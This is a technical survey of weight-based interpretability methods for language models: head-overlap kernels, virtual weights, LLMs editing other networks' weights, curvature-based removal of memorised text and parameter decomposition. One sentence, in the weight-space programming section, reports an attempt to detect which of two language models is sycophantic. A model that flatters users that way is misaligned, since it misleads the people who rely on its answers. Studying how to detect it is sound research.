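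$$\text{PK}(S, S') = \sum_{i=1}^{m} \cos^2\theta_i = \|U^\top U'\|_F^2.$$

The columns of $U$ and $U'$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span the two $m$-dimensional subspaces, and $\|\cdot\|_F^2$ is the sum of squared entries. The $\theta_i$ are principal angles. The first is the smallest angle between any direction in one subspace and any direction in the other, the second is the smallest among directions perpendicular to the first pair, and so on. Two planes in three dimensions that share a line and meet at right angles have a projection kernel of 1 + 0 = 1. If they meet at 60 degrees, it is 1 + 0.25 = 1.25. For two heads in GPT-2 Small, the maximum is 64, and two random subspaces of the same dimension would score about 5.3.

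Yamagiwa and colleagues checked their results against earlier work by other researchers, who had run GPT-2 Small on the indirect object task and identified the roles of 36 of its 144 heads. They ranked all 9,504 pairs of an earlier and a later head by overlap and tested whether heads with known roles came near the top. They measured this by average precision-recall, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and roughly 0.25 for a random one. The projection kernel scored 0.395 and the composition score 0.265. The projection kernel also scored higher in BLOOM-560M (0.268 to 0.141) and Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct (0.251 to 0.190). Many of its top pairs in GPT-2 Small were links that experiments had already found, such as links between heads that attend to the previous token and later induction heads.

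Heads with the same role should also read or write in similar subspaces. The projection kernel gave a pair of heads from the same class a larger overlap than a pair from outside it about 81 per cent of the time, compared with 79 per cent for the composition score. That is well above chance, but same-class pairs are so rare (only 15 of the 10,296 pairs are pairs of induction heads) that a list of the most similar pairs still contains mostly unrelated heads. The projection kernel can therefore help researchers choose which heads to investigate, but it can't sort them into classes by itself.

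The method did lead to one discovery. Head 7 in layer 4 overlapped with an unusual number of earlier and later heads, and when the researchers ran the model, they found that this head attends mostly to its own position. It may pass information forward, though the residual stream already does that. All three models had fewer than a billion parameters, and the method is harder to apply when heads share key and value weights, as they do in many current models.

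### Virtual weights

Multiplying matrices can also measure connections between much smaller units. If a neuron writes the vector $a$ and a later neuron reads the direction $b$, then $a \cdot b$ is the strength of the direct connection between them. It is called a virtual weight because it isn't a parameter of the model. The entries of an expanded OV matrix and the scores that rank the vocabulary for an MLP value are also virtual weights.

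Every virtual weight passes through the residual stream, which has far fewer dimensions than there are units to connect, so many of these weights must be crosstalk. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) tried to identify this crosstalk in a model small enough to study completely. Their one-layer transformer has a width of 256, a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens and 2.9 million parameters. They replaced its MLP neurons with 4,096 features from a transcoder, a separate network trained to reproduce the MLP's output with only a few features active at a time. All the connections between tokens, positions, features and outputs came to about 331 million virtual weights, over a hundred times the number of parameters.

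In one example, the model completes "ACETYLCHOL" + "IN" with "E", but the largest virtual weight from "IN" to any output token is to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. This weight is large only because 4,096 tokens have to share 256 dimensions, and contributions from the rest of the model normally outweigh it. Someone who read only the weights would wrongly conclude that the model had learned to predict "utions" after "IN".

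Turner and colleagues score each virtual weight in two ways. *Effectiveness* is how much the weight changes the model's predictions, for better or worse. If $a$ lists what the weight adds to each token's score and $p$ lists the model's probabilities, effectiveness is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\text{Var}_p(a)\big],$$

averaged over ordinary text. Suppose a weight adds 2 to the score of one token. If that token has a probability of 0.5, the variance is $2^2 \times 0.5 \times 0.5 = 1$ and the effectiveness is 0.5. If its probability is 0.001, the effectiveness is only 0.002. A large weight can thus have almost no effect because its target is never plausible when the weight is in use. *Helpfulness* is how much the loss rises, on average, when the researchers remove the weight. It is negative for weights that make predictions worse.

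The "utions" weight is harmful and about a thousand times less effective than the most effective weights from "IN". Ranking by effectiveness puts "T" first and "E" second. But the largest weights are sometimes among the most helpful. For one feature that responds to Chinese text, they favour the tokens that begin Chinese characters.

Removing the least effective 70 per cent of the virtual weights raised the loss by only 0.01, and removing 85 per cent raised it by 0.07. Removing the smallest weights instead did much more damage. The remaining weights are still hard to interpret. In a random sample of 7,765 weights, 47.6 per cent were helpful on average, though for many the effect was too small to be sure of. Keeping 90 per cent of the total helpfulness would take about 2.4 per cent of the virtual weights, or 8 million numbers, nearly three times as many as the original model has. The researchers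 suspect that better units than tokens and transcoder features would give a sparser description, but that a better way of scoring the current units would not.

Both scores have to be estimated from text, and Turner and colleagues used about 537 million tokens for effectiveness and a billion for some of the helpfulness estimates. The matrices alone give a list of possible connections, and only data can show which ones matter. The same caution applies to token lists from MLP values, OV matrices and singular vectors, which all rank virtual weights by size.

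### Language models that read and edit weights

In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* (November 2026), Takehi, Teoh and colleagues at MIT asked OpenAI's language model GPT-6 Astra to identify, repair or write neural networks without gradient descent. Using only the raw weights, Astra correctly named the game for each of four small game-playing networks of about 17,000 weights. It also correctly identified the shape for three small image generators.

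Two features made these networks easier to interpret. The prompt labelled the input channels with names such as "agent" and "moving objects", and the first-layer weights map directly onto the squares of the game board. In *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights*, Goedecke (2026) plots the size of those weights with three lines of code and argues that a person could recognise at least three of the four games from the pictures.

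Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, tested how much such reading depends on prior knowledge. Claude Opus 5.5 received about 125,000 weights of small image classifiers as plain text, with no tools. It recognised networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs of animals and vehicles. But it also answered CIFAR-10 for three networks trained on pictures of fast food and, with 45 per cent confidence, for weights that Ahmed had scrambled. When Ahmed changed the order of the output classes in another network, Claude still found which outputs belonged together, so it had read something real from the last layer. However, it named the classes by CIFAR-10's usual order and misidentified every class it interpreted. Most of these results come from single runs, and they concern a different model from Astra.

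Astra's results on language models were mixed. In three small character-level transformers, it identified exactly the attention heads that measurements showed to be copying. Maier (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming*, considers this the strongest part of an experiment that otherwise gave weak evidence, but notes that Astra used the method that Elhage and colleagues had published. Astra failed in all four attempts to tell from the weights alone which of two language models was sycophantic (inclined to agree with the user). When it could also see attention patterns on texts it chose, it got all three pairs right.

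In the headline experiment, Astra had to improve Qwen3.5-0.8B's mathematics using a Python session and up to 50 runs of the model. It found that the model often repeats itself until it reaches the length limit, and linked this to one direction that the MLPs of two layers write into the residual stream. Astra subtracted that direction from 131,072 weights, or 0.016 per cent of the total. The score on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, rose from 7.9 to 48.1 per cent, and the share of answers that hit the length limit fell from 93 to 33 per cent.

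Astra's repair of Qwen works, but Astra ran the model to find it. *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post* (Honnibal, 2026) points out that the experiments that read raw weights used quite different techniques from the one that fixed Qwen. With only 25 runs of the model, Astra's edit reached just 14.1 per cent. Once the loops had been identified, the repair also didn't require a language model's reasoning. *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?* (Barry, 2026) gets the same effect with a standard optimisation method that took a couple of minutes and changed an eighth as many weights.

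The edit also added no mathematical knowledge, since Gemma 3 270M, which rarely gets stuck in loops, improved from 6.8 to at most 7.7 per cent. Qwen's weights must already have held the ability to solve the problems, and the 131,072 edited weights controlled whether the model could use it.

*WeightBench* (Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi, 2026) has since turned such tasks into a benchmark that limits how often an agent can run the network. On reading tasks, scored from 0 to 1, GPT-6.1-sol averaged 0.93 and Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 0.74. None of the tested models repaired a language model nearly as well as a gradient-based fix did. The Claude models were also no better than chance at recognising edits that can't work because the network never learned the necessary knowledge, and GPT-6.1-sol did worse.

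Language models can also write new behaviour into weights. In *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (2026), an editor model received another model's weights, sixteen worked examples of a task and at most fifty runs. Its edits were key-value memory units that responded only in a particular context. They usually left the edited model's general abilities intact but stopped working when the prompt was worded differently.

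## Separating weights by loss curvature

Singular value decomposition orders the parts of a weight matrix by how strongly they act on an input, whether or not such inputs ever occur. *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues, 2025) instead orders them by how much the model's loss depends on them across a sample of training text. In the paper's tests, deleting the parts that the loss depended on least removed most of a language model's ability to recite training text but preserved most of its ability to reason.

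### Sharp for one example, flat on average

At the end of training, the slope of the loss is close to zero, so a small change to the weights affects the loss mainly through its curvature. If the weights move a distance $t$ in a direction with curvature $h$, the loss rises by about $\tfrac{1}{2}ht^2$. A step of 0.1 raises the loss by 0.5 if the curvature is 100, and by 0.0005 if the curvature is 0.1.

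Earlier work had linked memorisation to high curvature. In *Memorization Through the Lens of Curvature of Loss Function Around Samples*, Garg, Ravikumar and Roy measured how far a network had memorised a training image by the curvature of the loss with respect to that image, rather than the weights. The intuition is the same for both. A network that has memorised one example has no general rule for answering it, so a small change to the image or the weights spoils its answer. *A loss curvature account of fine-tuning fragility* reports a similar effect for weights in Pythia-70M. When the fine-tuning data were narrower, the loss on those data curved more sharply along the direction in which later training moved the weights.

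Merullo and colleagues delete directions with *low* curvature because they average curvature over many examples, and a direction that only one example uses can have a low average even if its curvature for that example is high. Suppose a model has memorised 1,000 passages, each through a different direction in the weights, and each direction has a curvature of 100 for its own passage and zero for the rest. The average curvature of each direction is then 0.1. A direction that all 1,000 passages use, with a curvature of 1 for each, has an average of 1, ten times as high. Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues (2026) show in *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks* that, in general, averaging over a dataset divides the curvature of a direction that only one example uses by the size of the dataset.

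Averaging dilutes these individual directions. Merullo and colleagues write that the directions "largely cancel", but the kind of curvature they measure is never negative, so it cannot cancel.

The alignment measurements by Eichin and colleagues partly support this account. Other text barely interfered with recollected passages, as one would expect if those passages depend on directions that little else uses. But it did interfere with recited passages, so those must share some directions with other text.

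### Approximating the curvature of a weight matrix

One MLP matrix in OLMo 2 7B has 45 million weights. A full description of its curvature is a matrix with an entry for every pair of weights, or about two million billion entries. Merullo and colleagues instead use K-FAC (Kronecker-factored approximate curvature), which James Martens and Roger Grosse developed in 2015 to speed up training. K-FAC approximates the full curvature matrix using two much smaller ones, with 138 million entries in total.

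Let $a$ be the activation vector that enters the weight matrix $W$ at one token, and let $g$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the matrix's output $Wa$. The gradient with respect to $W$ itself is then the outer product $ga^\top$. If $W$ changes along a rank-one component $uv^\top$, where $u$ and $v$ have length one, the slope of the loss is $(u\cdot g)(v\cdot a)$. The Fisher information in that direction is the average of this slope squared:

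$$\mathbb{E}\big[(u\cdot g)^2 (v\cdot a)^2\big] \approx \mathbb{E}\big[(u\cdot g)^2\big]\,\mathbb{E}\big[(v\cdot a)^2\big] = (u^\top G\,u)(v^\top A\,v).$$

Here $A = \mathbb{E}[aa^\top]$ describes which inputs are common, and $G = \mathbb{E}[gg^\top]$ describes which changes to the output affect the loss. The method computes the gradients using tokens drawn from the model's own predictions, because the Fisher information then equals the average curvature. It therefore needs only unlabelled text. The whole approximation is usually written $F \approx G \otimes A$, where the Kronecker product $\otimes$ contains every product of an entry of $G$ with an entry of $A$.

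The approximate equality assumes that activations and gradients are statistically independent. *Steering by Influence* (2026) points out that they aren't in practice, and a refinement called EK-FAC is meant to correct for this. K-FAC also treats each weight matrix separately, so it misses any effect of changing two layers together.

The fact editors MEMIT and AlphaEdit protect existing facts with a matrix that *Moir* (2026) identifies as an estimate of $A$. Neither method uses $G$, but by *Moir*'s analysis, including it would not change an edit that must produce an exact output for the new key. $G$ does matter for deletion, because a matrix may read a direction often and still write something that barely affects the loss.

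### Choosing which components to keep

$A$ and $G$ each have a set of perpendicular eigenvectors, which are directions that the matrix stretches without turning. The eigenvalue is the amount of stretching. Let $v_j$ be the eigenvectors of $A$, with eigenvalues $\mu_j$, and let $u_i$ be those of $G$, with eigenvalues $\lambda_i$. The weight matrix is exactly

$$W = \sum_{i,j} C_{ij}\,u_i v_j^\top, \qquad C_{ij} = u_i^\top W v_j.$$

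Since every writing direction $u_i$ pairs with every reading direction $v_j$, an MLP matrix in OLMo 2 7B has 45 million of these components, as many as it has weights. SVD would give at most 4,096. The curvature of a component is $\lambda_i\mu_j$. Merullo and colleagues rank the components by this product and keep the highest-ranked ones until their curvatures add up to a chosen share of the total, which they call curvature mass. They set the coefficients $C_{ij}$ of all the others to zero.

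Suppose $G$ has eigenvalues 4 and 1 and $A$ has eigenvalues 9 and 1. The four products are 36, 9, 4 and 1, which add up to 50. To keep 90 per cent of the curvature mass, we keep the first two components, whose products add up to exactly 45. The coefficients in the table are arbitrary.

| $\lambda_i$ | $\mu_j$ | Curvature $\lambda_i\mu_j$ | Coefficient $C_{ij}$ | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 9 | 36 | 2 | Yes |
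| 1 | 9 | 9 | 1 | Yes |
| 4 | 1 | 4 | 3 | No |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 | No |

Both surviving components read the same direction, so the edited matrix ignores any input along the other one.

The rule ignores the coefficients, and here it deletes the largest one. Removing a component changes $W$ by $C_{ij}$ in that direction, so the estimated rise in loss is $\tfrac{1}{2}C_{ij}^2\lambda_i\mu_j$, or 72, 4.5, 18 and 12.5 for the four rows. By this estimate, removing the second component would raise the loss least. *K-FAC Memorization Suppression*, an outside project to reproduce the edit in the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2, includes a planned comparison of the original rule with one that uses $C_{ij}^2$. The project has published code and expected values, but no results.

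### Removing recitation from OLMo 2

Merullo and colleagues estimated $A$ and $G$ from about 20 million tokens of OLMo 2's training data. They first checked whether memorised passages rely on low-curvature directions. At the input to the MLP in layer 22 of the 7B model, memorised text activated the bottom half of the directions 23 per cent more strongly than ordinary text did, while ordinary text activated the top tenth 26 per cent more strongly. Singular vectors also separated the two kinds of text in some layers, but the separation did not consistently follow their order from strongest to weakest.

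They then edited the gate and up matrices in layers 23, 24 and 25 of the model's 32 layers, keeping 60 per cent of the curvature mass. They compared this with BalancedSubnet, which trains an on-off switch for each MLP weight to raise the loss on a list of passages to forget while keeping it low on other text. *Mitigating Memorization In Language Models* (2024) had tested 17 ways to reduce memorisation and found that unlearning methods as a group did far better than the alternatives, and that BalancedSubnet was the best unlearning method.

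In the main test, the model received 64 tokens of a passage from the training data and had to produce the next 48. BalancedSubnet used half of these passages for training, and the table gives results for the other half. In a second test, the model had to produce the last eight tokens of historical quotations, which neither edit had used.

| Model | Method | Training passages recited | Quotations recited | Perplexity |
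|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | None | 99.9% | 99.9% | 19.04 |
| | BalancedSubnet | 6.0% | 60.0% | 23.59 |
| | Curvature edit | 3.4% | 16.1% | 22.84 |
| | SVD truncation | 3.0% | 17.5% | 22.49 |
| 1B | None | 98.5% | 98.5% | 23.19 |
| | BalancedSubnet | 3.0% | 57.0% | 25.41 |
| | Curvature edit | 2.8% | 27.7% | 26.53 |
| | SVD truncation | 3.2% | 39.6% | 26.94 |

The two methods differ most clearly on the quotations. BalancedSubnet learned to suppress text like the passages on its list, and it left most quotations intact. The curvature edit used no such list and suppressed far more quotations. This suggests that different kinds of memorised text share a region of the curvature ranking, even if each passage has its own directions within it.

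After the curvature edit, only 8.8 per cent of the 7B model's continuations were at least three-quarters correct. On average, correcting a continuation would have meant changing about 70 per cent of its tokens, although one early mistake can make everything after it wrong. When prompted with the opening of the first Harry Potter book, the edited model gave the Dursleys' address as "Privet Drive, London", but it still recited the preamble to the United States Constitution.

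BalancedSubnet had better (lower) perplexity in the 1B model, and in the 7B model it changed the ranking of the ten most likely next tokens less. But when it detected memorised text, it often produced nonsense, such as the word "measure" repeated over and over.

SVD truncation, which had improved GPT-J's recall of facts in the LASER experiments, performed almost as well as the curvature edit in the 7B model without using gradients or activations. Merullo and colleagues suggest that a trained matrix may act most strongly on the inputs that occur most often, so rankings by singular value and by curvature would partly agree. The 7B results alone therefore give little reason to prefer curvature to plain SVD for suppressing recitation. The curvature edit had a clear advantage on quotations only in the 1B model.

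Neither edit is fully unsupervised. Merullo and colleagues tried many combinations of layers and thresholds, and used memorised passages to pick the best. The choice of layers 23 to 25 therefore shows where an edit works, but doesn't show where training stored the text. Eichin and colleagues' measurements pointed to much lower layers. The edit also leaves attention weights unchanged, although recitation depends on attention too.

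Some of the suppressed text is probably still in the weights. When Merullo and colleagues shifted the starting point of the prompt, the average number of tokens reproduced exactly rose from 6.6 to 13.3 for their edited model and from 4.6 to 9.8 for BalancedSubnet. They don't claim to have erased the passages, and they expect that further training could bring some of them back.

### From recitation to reasoning

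The edit also reduced the model's abilities other than recitation, to very different degrees. Merullo and colleagues grouped a selection of tests by type and compared the edited 7B model's scores with the original's. The edited model's scores were 95 to 106 per cent of the original's for logical reasoning and 93 to 99 per cent for open-book questions, where the prompt contains the source text. They were lower for closed-book questions (74 to 86 per cent) and arithmetic (66 to 74 per cent), and lowest for recitation (3 to 16 per cent).

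| Test | What it requires | Original | Curvature edit | BalancedSubnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean expressions | Logic | 76.4% | 81.2% | 75.6% |
| TriviaQA with source text | Open-book recall | 76.0% | 72.0% | 70.8% |
| TriviaQA | Closed-book recall | 78.0% | 64.8% | 76.6% |
| PopQA | Closed-book recall | 80.7% | 59.8% | 77.9% |
| GSM8K | Arithmetic word problems | 67.5% | 44.7% | 61.0% |
| Multi-step arithmetic | Arithmetic | 29.2% | 11.6% | 27.2% |

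On TriviaQA, the edited model kept 95 per cent of its score when the prompt included the source text, but only 83 per cent when it had to answer from its weights.

Any damage to a model might hurt tasks that need an exact answer more than yes-or-no questions. BalancedSubnet, a rough control for this, raised perplexity slightly more than the curvature edit did but preserved most of the facts and arithmetic. The curvature edit's damage to both therefore seems to come from the particular components it removes. That damage also makes the edit a poor choice for someone who wants to stop recitation but keep the model's knowledge.

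The improvement in logic is less convincing. The edited model answered 12 more of the 250 Boolean expressions correctly than the original did. In the one example that Merullo and colleagues print, it gets the right answer by luck. Like the original model, it wrongly evaluates "False or not True" as true, but it then combines this with "and False", which gives false whatever came before. Scores on some other reasoning tests fell, including one on following directions, where the score dropped from 70.8 to 62.4 per cent.

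Accuracy fell most on the rarer types of fact. In a set of 26 relations, accuracy changed by a few percentage points at most on questions about a country's largest city or a band's lead singer, but fell by 78 per cent of its original value on questions about companies' chief executives. The frequency ranking is approximate, since it comes from an earlier OLMo model with different training data. Still, this result is what one would expect from averaging curvature over a sample of text. Few passages depend on who runs a particular company, so the directions that store such facts will have low average curvature.

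### Does the model memorise its arithmetic?

GSM8K's word problems need both reasoning and calculation, and the edit seems to damage calculation itself. In one problem about sheep, the edited model wrote out the same steps as the original, reached 20 + 80 + 160 and answered 220 instead of 260. On a broad set of exam questions, its score fell from 23.4 to 15.8 per cent in mathematics and stayed at about 26 per cent in computer science.

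Merullo and colleagues offer two explanations. The model may have memorised individual sums, and the edit deleted them. Or it may calculate by a precise method that relies on directions few other tasks use, and the edit broke that method.

At 2 bits per parameter, memorising the sums of all pairs of two-digit numbers would take only about 30,000 parameters, because there are 8,100 ordered pairs and each sum takes fewer than 8 bits to specify. The activations are also consistent with memorisation, since simple sums activated the low-curvature directions more strongly than ordinary text did. But a precise method that the model rarely uses would show the same pattern, because a calculation step that few tokens need can have low average curvature, just as a stored answer can.

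The errors slightly favour the second explanation. If the model stored each sum separately, common sums should survive better than rare ones, as common relations did. Yet the errors include the sheep problem, which involved round numbers, and accuracy fell from 62.4 to 39.6 per cent on a test of counting objects in a list, which needs only small numbers. This evidence is weak, because the sheep problem is a single example and the counting test also requires the model to decide which objects to count.

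A better test would be to re-estimate the curvature from text that contains many different sums. If the model used one method for every sum, the directions for that method would then have much higher average curvature, and the edit should keep them. If each sum had its own direction, most of those directions would still be used rarely in the sample, and the edit would still remove them. Merullo and colleagues did not report such a test and leave the question open.

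### Networks trained on false labels

Like Maini and colleagues, Merullo and colleagues used false image labels to force a network to memorise. They trained an 86-million-parameter vision transformer on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, with false labels on 10 per cent of the images. They then edited both MLP matrices in the first and last layers, keeping 75 per cent of the curvature mass.

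| Version | False labels reproduced | True label given instead | Accuracy on new images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 81.6% | 10.5% | 67.0% |
| SVD truncation | 3.5% | 58.9% | 67.8% |
| Curvature edit | 3.5% | 66.5% | 71.7% |

The middle column gives the strongest evidence that memorised and general information were separable. The edited network gave the correct label for most of the mislabelled images, even though training had penalised it for doing so. It must have been able to recognise the objects before the edit, but the memorised labels overrode its answers. Accuracy on new images also rose, though not to the 77.2 per cent that the same design reached when trained without false labels.

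In October 2026, Bernstein and colleagues followed this up using networks small enough that they could calculate each layer's Fisher matrix exactly, without K-FAC. They trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 and 500 images of random noise with random labels. When they kept only the top 45 or so directions in the first layer, accuracy on real photographs stayed close to its maximum, but the network gave fewer than 30 per cent of the noise images the labels it had learned for them. In the last layer, no cutoff separated the photographs from the noise in this way. The effect is therefore not an artefact of K-FAC, but it doesn't occur in every layer.

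The separation also depends on the data used to measure curvature. When Bernstein and colleagues gave false labels to 10 per cent of the real photographs, they found a clear separation across the whole network only if they left the mislabelled photographs out of the sample. When they included them, the top directions mixed true and false labels, and only particular layers still showed some separation. This makes the method harder to apply to language models, because developers can't easily remove every memorised passage from a sample of training text.

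The dilution argument explains only part of this result. In the first layer, real photographs contributed most to the high-curvature directions and noise images to the low-curvature ones, as the argument predicts. But correctly and falsely labelled photographs contributed in the same proportion throughout the ranking. The edit still partly separated these two groups, so something other than dilution must be involved.

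Bernstein and colleagues also trained small transformers on a task closer to language modelling. Each prompt contained input-output pairs related by a hidden rule, $y = w\cdot x$, and the model had to predict the next output. When trained on a limited set of rules, the models first learned to infer $w$ from the prompt and later memorised the training rules. Keeping only the top directions in the second block's MLP made predictions worse for the memorised rules and better for new ones, and recovered roughly half of the ability the models had lost since their best point in training. The same edit to the block's attention layer made predictions worse for both. These results give some support to editing only the MLPs, at least in a three-block model.

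A simple linear model shows both why such edits can help and why they also delete useful information. Suppose each training example has $r$ informative features and $d$ random ones, which identify the example like a barcode but predict nothing. If some labels are wrong, a model fitted to $n$ examples will partly use the barcodes to reproduce the errors. Deleting the barcode weights lowers the expected squared error on new examples by

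$$\sigma^2\,\frac{d}{n-r-d-1},$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the total variance of the label noise. With 10 informative features and 100 barcode features, the fraction is 0.5 for 311 training examples and 0.1 for 1,111. But in a real network, nobody knows which directions are barcodes. If an informative feature varies too little, its direction becomes mixed with the barcode directions, and a cutoff removes both. Facts about company executives may have suffered from the curvature edit for a similar reason.

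Curvature predicts the effect of very small changes to the weights, but all these edits make a large change by deleting thousands or millions of components. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that a large change in the weights may still only slightly change what the network computes, but they did not test this.

### Writing into flat directions

Low-curvature directions may also be a good place to add information, because changes there should do little harm. *CrispEdit* (Ikram, Firouzkouhi and colleagues, 2026) uses K-FAC to estimate the curvature once, on text that represents the abilities to be preserved. It then trains the model on new facts by gradient descent, and at every step removes the part of the gradient that lies along high-curvature components. Once the curvature is available, 3,000 edits take six minutes on one GPU.

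In tests on models including Llama 3 8B, editing with CrispEdit reduced general abilities by less than 1 per cent on average. Ikram and colleagues also proved that AlphaEdit is a more restrictive version of the same idea. AlphaEdit allows only changes that leave a layer's output the same on protected inputs, while CrispEdit also allows output changes that barely affect the loss.

This can be reconciled with the damage to OLMo 2, even though the CrispEdit benchmarks included GSM8K, because CrispEdit adds a limited change to the flat directions, whereas Merullo and colleagues deleted nearly everything the edited matrices stored there. Rare facts could be more vulnerable. If they depend on flat directions, new facts written there may interfere with them, and benchmarks of common abilities would barely show the loss.

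Another way to limit side effects is to intervene only when the model seems to be reciting. Zhang and colleagues compute directions from activations and gradients at the tokens that a model predicts much better than a reference model that has had less exposure to the text. During generation, their method subtracts a correction from the residual stream only when the activation along one of these directions passes a threshold. This leaves the weights unchanged, so they still contain the memorised text. The method suppressed recitation about as well as strong existing methods and needed 10 to 100 times less computation than those that rely on optimisation.

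Curvature may be less useful for identifying which components belong to the same mechanism. In *Functioning coactivation, not Fisher, recovers published residual-MLP mechanisms*, Mayner compared Fisher information with a simpler measure, based on which parts are active on the same inputs, for grouping the rank-one parts of small networks. The simpler measure recovered the known mechanisms better, contrary to Mayner's prediction, and also outperformed K-FAC in a language model with 67 million parameters.

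## Learned decomposition of weights into subcomponents

Singular value decomposition and the curvature method both split a matrix along perpendicular directions, so they mix associations whose keys or values overlap. Parameter decomposition drops this constraint and finds the directions by training. The parts should add up to the original weights, and the model should need only a few of them on any one input. If one piece of the weights looks up Kenya's capital and another closes brackets, a good decomposition would separate the two, and a prompt about Kenya's capital would need only the first.

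### From whole-network parts to rank-one parts

Braun and colleagues proposed the first such method, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), in 2025. APD split a network's weights into parts, each of which was a complete set of weights for the whole network. It used gradients to estimate how much each part contributed on a given input, kept the few that contributed most, and trained the parts so that those few reproduced the network's output.

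*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) lists three problems with APD. It needs a great deal of memory, since splitting a network of 28 million weights into ten thousand parts would mean storing 280 billion numbers. The experimenter has to guess in advance how many parts an input needs, and APD finds the right parts only within a narrow range of settings. APD also relies on gradients, which are often a poor guide to what a network needs.

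Stochastic Parameter Decomposition (SPD) splits weights into rank-one parts called subcomponents, each confined to one weight matrix. A subcomponent of a 768 by 3,072 matrix takes 3,840 numbers to store, instead of the 2.4 million in the full matrix. Small trained networks predict which subcomponents the model needs on each input, and SPD tests the predictions by removing random amounts of the others. SPD recovered the known mechanisms of several toy networks, including two that were too hard for Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition (APD).

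Removing subcomponents at random rarely produces the most damaging combinations, however, and this became a serious problem when the researchers moved on to language models. Bushnaq and colleagues (2026) therefore added an adversary that searches for those combinations during training. They call the new method adversarial parameter decomposition and abbreviate it VPD because APD was already in use.

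### How VPD works

VPD writes each weight matrix as

$$W = \sum_{c=1}^{C} u_c v_c^\top + \Delta.$$

Subcomponent $c$ reads from the direction $v_c$ and writes to the direction $u_c$. The number of subcomponents $C$ can be larger than the rank of the matrix, so associations in superposition can each have their own subcomponent. The remainder $\Delta$ is the part of the matrix that the subcomponents leave out, and VPD treats it as unneeded on every input.

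At each token position, a second network gives every subcomponent a causal importance $g_c$ between 0 and 1. A value of 1 means that the subcomponent has to stay. A value of 0 means that removing any amount of it should leave the model's output unchanged. To check these values, VPD multiplies each subcomponent by a mask

$$m_c = g_c + (1 - g_c)\,r_c, \qquad 0 \le r_c \le 1.$$

The mask is always 1 when $g_c$ is 1, and can be anything from 0.4 to 1 when $g_c$ is 0.4. The model then runs with $\sum_c m_c u_c v_c^\top$ in place of $W$, and its output should stay nearly the same for every choice of the $r_c$.

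Parts that cancel each other can pass a simpler test, which removes all the unneeded parts together and checks the output once. Suppose a network has a single weight of 3, and a decomposition writes it as 3 + 5 − 5 and marks only the 3 as needed. Removing the 5 and the −5 together leaves 3, so the output is right. Removing only the −5 gives 8, and removing only the 5 gives −2. VPD's stricter rule would therefore count both the 5 and the −5 as needed. VPD also penalises importance, which favours removing them during training.

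A larger version of the same trick could memorise the training data. The decomposition could have a separate part for each training text, which produces the right output for that text by itself, plus a last part that makes the sum equal the original weights. Keeping only the part for the current text would reproduce the model's output exactly, but the parts would have nothing to do with how the model works.

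Random masks would detect the 5 and −5, because they change the weight by 1.7 on average, but they are much worse at detecting many small cancellations. If 100 unneeded parts each add 0.1 and another 100 each add −0.1, random masks typically change the total by about 0.4, while a mask that removes only the negative parts changes it by 10. VPD's adversary finds such masks by using gradient ascent on the $r_c$ to push the model's output as far as possible from the original.

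An adversary with no limits would make even good decompositions fail. In superposition, the unused subcomponents always add a little crosstalk, and an adversary could keep all the positive contributions and remove the negative ones. But crosstalk varies from text to text, while a flaw in the decomposition affects many texts in the same way. For evaluation, the adversary therefore must use the same $r_c$ for every text in a batch. In training, it keeps its $r_c$ between batches and improves them by a few steps on each one.

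The full loss has five terms.

| Term | What it penalises |
|---|---|
| Random reconstruction | Changes in the model's output under random masks |
| Adversarial reconstruction | Changes in the output under the adversary's masks |
| Importance | The total causal importance at each position |
| Frequency | Subcomponents that the model needs on many tokens |
| Remainder | The size of $\Delta$ |

The frequency term helps separate unrelated associations that add up to a single rank-one matrix, for example because they write the same vector. Suppose two such associations are each needed on 100 tokens, and never on the same token. The importance penalty is then 200 whether or not they share a subcomponent. The frequency term is roughly $n\log_2(1+n)$ for a subcomponent needed on $n$ tokens. It comes to 1,530 for one shared subcomponent and 1,332 in total for two separate ones, so training favours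 separating them.

### Results on a four-layer model

Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, which they had trained on part of the Pile. They split its 24 attention and MLP matrices into 38,912 subcomponents. By the end of training, only 9,972 were in use, and the model needed an average of 205 at each token position. They left out the embeddings, which hold more than half of this model's weights, so the decomposition can't show what is stored there.

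| Subcomponents kept | Loss | Equivalent share of training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All, without the remainder | 2.72 | 82% |
| Random masks | 2.84 | 27% |
| Importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

The last column shows how far into its training the original model reached the same loss. With only the needed subcomponents, the model predicts text about as well as the original did after 12 per cent of its training. Because loss falls slowly late in training, the gap from the fully trained model is smaller than that figure suggests. Perplexity rises from about 15 to 19.

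The adversarial results are weaker. The divergence from the original model's predictions was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching for harmful masks, 25 after 160 steps and 40 after 320. A model that gave all 50,277 tokens the same probability would diverge by at most 10.8, so removing the wrong set of supposedly unneeded subcomponents makes the model far worse than uniform guessing. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that a decomposition only has to withstand the removals people are likely to make, but they don't know how much robustness that requires.

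One example shows how much the adversary matters when explaining a single prediction. After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. With only six subcomponents switched on, this rises to 0.895. Four of them carry gender information forward from "princess", and the other two respond to the verb and favour a pronoun. But when the adversary can switch other subcomponents back on, the probability falls below 0.0005. A search that includes the adversary keeps 150 subcomponents, and even then the probability falls to 0.443. The six are sufficient for the answer, but they leave out most of the computation, including whatever holds back competing predictions. The same objection applies to other methods that look for small circuits by switching everything else off, including some that work with neurons.

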